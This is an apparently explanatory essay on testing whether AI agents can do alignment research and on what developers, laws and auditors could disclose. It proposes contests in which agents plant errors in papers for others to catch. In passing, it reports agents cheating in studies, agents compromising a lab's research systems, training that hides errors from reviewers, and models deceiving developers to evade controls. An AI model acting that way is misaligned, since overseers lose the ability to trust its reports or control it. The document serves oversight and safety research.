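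In the most direct test, researchers would give an agent the records of a real project, such as drafts, meeting notes and code, and compare how well it and people continue the work. For example, a team might notice a surprising result in the third month and discover in the fourth that a scoring error caused it. An agent given the records through the third month might find the error, or it might write a paper that confidently presents the result as real.

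Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test with their two unpublished papers, as did Epoch AI with its recent training method, and the agents did badly in both. But those agents started from a question or a target. An agent that takes over a half-finished project can build on the team's early judgement, so this test should be easier, and failing it would be stronger evidence against the plan. The newer models in Epoch AI's test had probably read about the method, which shows how quickly test material becomes outdated. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs for some experiments, because more finished research would be new to them.

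They would use finished projects for two other experiments. In one, non-experts would try to solve the problems with agents' help, while the experimenters vary the teams' make-up and how they review work to see which arrangement most often reaches the correct result. In the other, developers would train agents on various easily checked tasks and see which kind of training most improves their performance on the finished projects. This would test the hope that good judgement carries over from checkable work, because nobody can measure that carry-over on problems that are still open.

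Success here would matter more in the long run than a gain on one production model. Cotton-Barratt accepts that good engineering might make every system safe, but thinks that without better conceptual research a developer could not be very confident of this, and would have to wonder with each new generation whether its luck had run out. But anyone who could automate conceptual research well "should be approximately done". Finished projects can test only part of that ability, because most of them reached an answer, and nobody can yet reliably say whether a much more capable model would be safe.

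### Errors planted in AI-written research

The argument that AI research could mislead people without anyone noticing depends on how many errors get past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring this with a contest. A red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to catch them using its own agents. The result would be a catalogue of the errors that escape, their severity, and the most effective review methods.

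Suppose reviewers check 100 papers, ten of which contain a planted error. They flag 27, including nine of the ten with errors. The other 18 are sound, so two flags in three are false alarms that somebody has to investigate. Catching 90 per cent of the errors is also little reassurance if the safety assessment depends on the paper they missed.

Software engineers have long planted bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 90 per cent of the planted errors and 45 real ones, there are probably about 50 real errors in all, of which about five are still undetected. This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect real errors to be harder to find, because training agents to please reviewers leaves the errors that reviewers miss. A low catch rate would therefore be strong evidence against the plan, stronger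 than a high one would be in its favour.

The contest could also miss a doubtful assumption that all the papers share, even if each paper is otherwise sound. To address this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict connected events, because an agent can be right about each event and still badly wrong about how likely they are to happen together.

Another proposal would give reviewers less to read. One agent would periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with more accurate predictions earning a higher score. People could then check and combine a handful of studies instead of hundreds. They would still need to know whether errors in the original papers had carried over into the new studies. The red team could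 test this by planting errors in the originals.

### What a sincere developer could publish

A published share of resources means little unless the developer says what it is a share of. The developer should report alignment's share of all the computing power it used in a given quarter, and the same for its agents' working time. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, by contrast, covered a fixed amount of computing power. Work that makes a model both safer and more useful should be listed separately, so that readers can choose whether to count it as alignment.

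An auditor could check the share of a company's computing time spent on alignment research without reading every record. The auditor would draw a random sample of 400 units of computing time from the company's logs, read the job behind each one, and decide whether it was really alignment research. If the true share were 20 per cent, the sample would normally give a figure between 16 and 24 per cent. The developers' headline figures for 2026 do not include this share.

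Developers have done a little better on tasks and dates. OpenAI has a date for its automated AI researcher, but that is a goal for AI research in general. Anthropic wrote in August that it plans to study automated alignment training further on production-grade models, but it didn't say when. It could, for example, promise to run the test with three copies by a certain month and publish the result whatever the outcome. The four years of OpenAI's pledge end in July 2027, and the company could then report how it used the computing power. A detailed report would help its case considerably, and a refusal would be hard to explain after so much public argument.

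Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing failures. It reported that its April method brought no statistically significant improvement on a production model, and both of its studies describe agents that cheated. But these admissions came alongside impressive successes and did the company little harm, and outsiders can't tell how many failed studies went unpublished. Chen and colleagues solved a similar problem by making their agents fix a written description of each method before seeing its results. A company could likewise file a list of its planned safety studies with an outside body, so that people could ask about any that never appeared.

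The hardest test is a stopping condition, which must name the measurement, the threshold, the work that would stop and the person or body that decides. The developer must also obey it when a profitable model is ready and a rival is close behind, because a condition that has never required a sacrifice reveals almost nothing about whether the developer would stop. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise became a burden, and OpenAI's current one applies only "as needed". OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in July 2026 after agents had compromised its research systems, which suggests that it will accept some delay. But a company's decisions are easier to predict if it has published a threshold than if it judges each incident as it comes.

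### What laws and auditors would bring into the open

SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its main disclosure section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, does not require them to publish how much computing power they use for alignment. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so it should cover agents that do research. Developers send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to a state office, normally every three months, but the section does not require them to publish the summaries.

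The law could still make promises harder to break, because it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer wrote a stopping condition into its framework, ignoring that condition would be illegal. But the developer could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's open withdrawal of its pause commitment would presumably have satisfied that rule.

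SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This makes misleading claims a little riskier for developers, though the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It might well cover a false figure for alignment's share of computing power, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a stated hope that AI will one day solve alignment.

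New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so the requirements could become stronger later. But an amendment weakened the original act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer.

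Illinois law comes closest to providing what these tests need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits, whereas Illinois's SB 315 will require one every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

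The audit checks whether a developer meets the law's requirements for its safety framework, so the public will learn only what the framework allows an auditor to check. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. If a company included its alignment share and a stopping condition, an outsider would check both every year, which is a good reason to ask developers to include them.

SB 315 will also require developers to report some failures to the state within 72 hours. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public will see only anonymised totals, in an annual report that starts in 2029. The law also protects some whistleblowers, mainly staff who deal with the risk of serious incidents and who report a substantial danger or a violation. It might not have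 covered the people who told a journalist that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power.

The White House accord works sooner but more privately. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Such an auditor could find faults in a company's safety tests, which would help show whether its results are reliable. Under the terms Mascellino reports, the auditor does not have to examine how much the company spends on alignment or disclose anything to the public.

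SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same day, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders may learn most from the roadmap for safety controls that each company has to announce by 31 December. If a roadmap names an alignment task, a date and a test result that would delay a release, it will go further than anything these companies now have in force.
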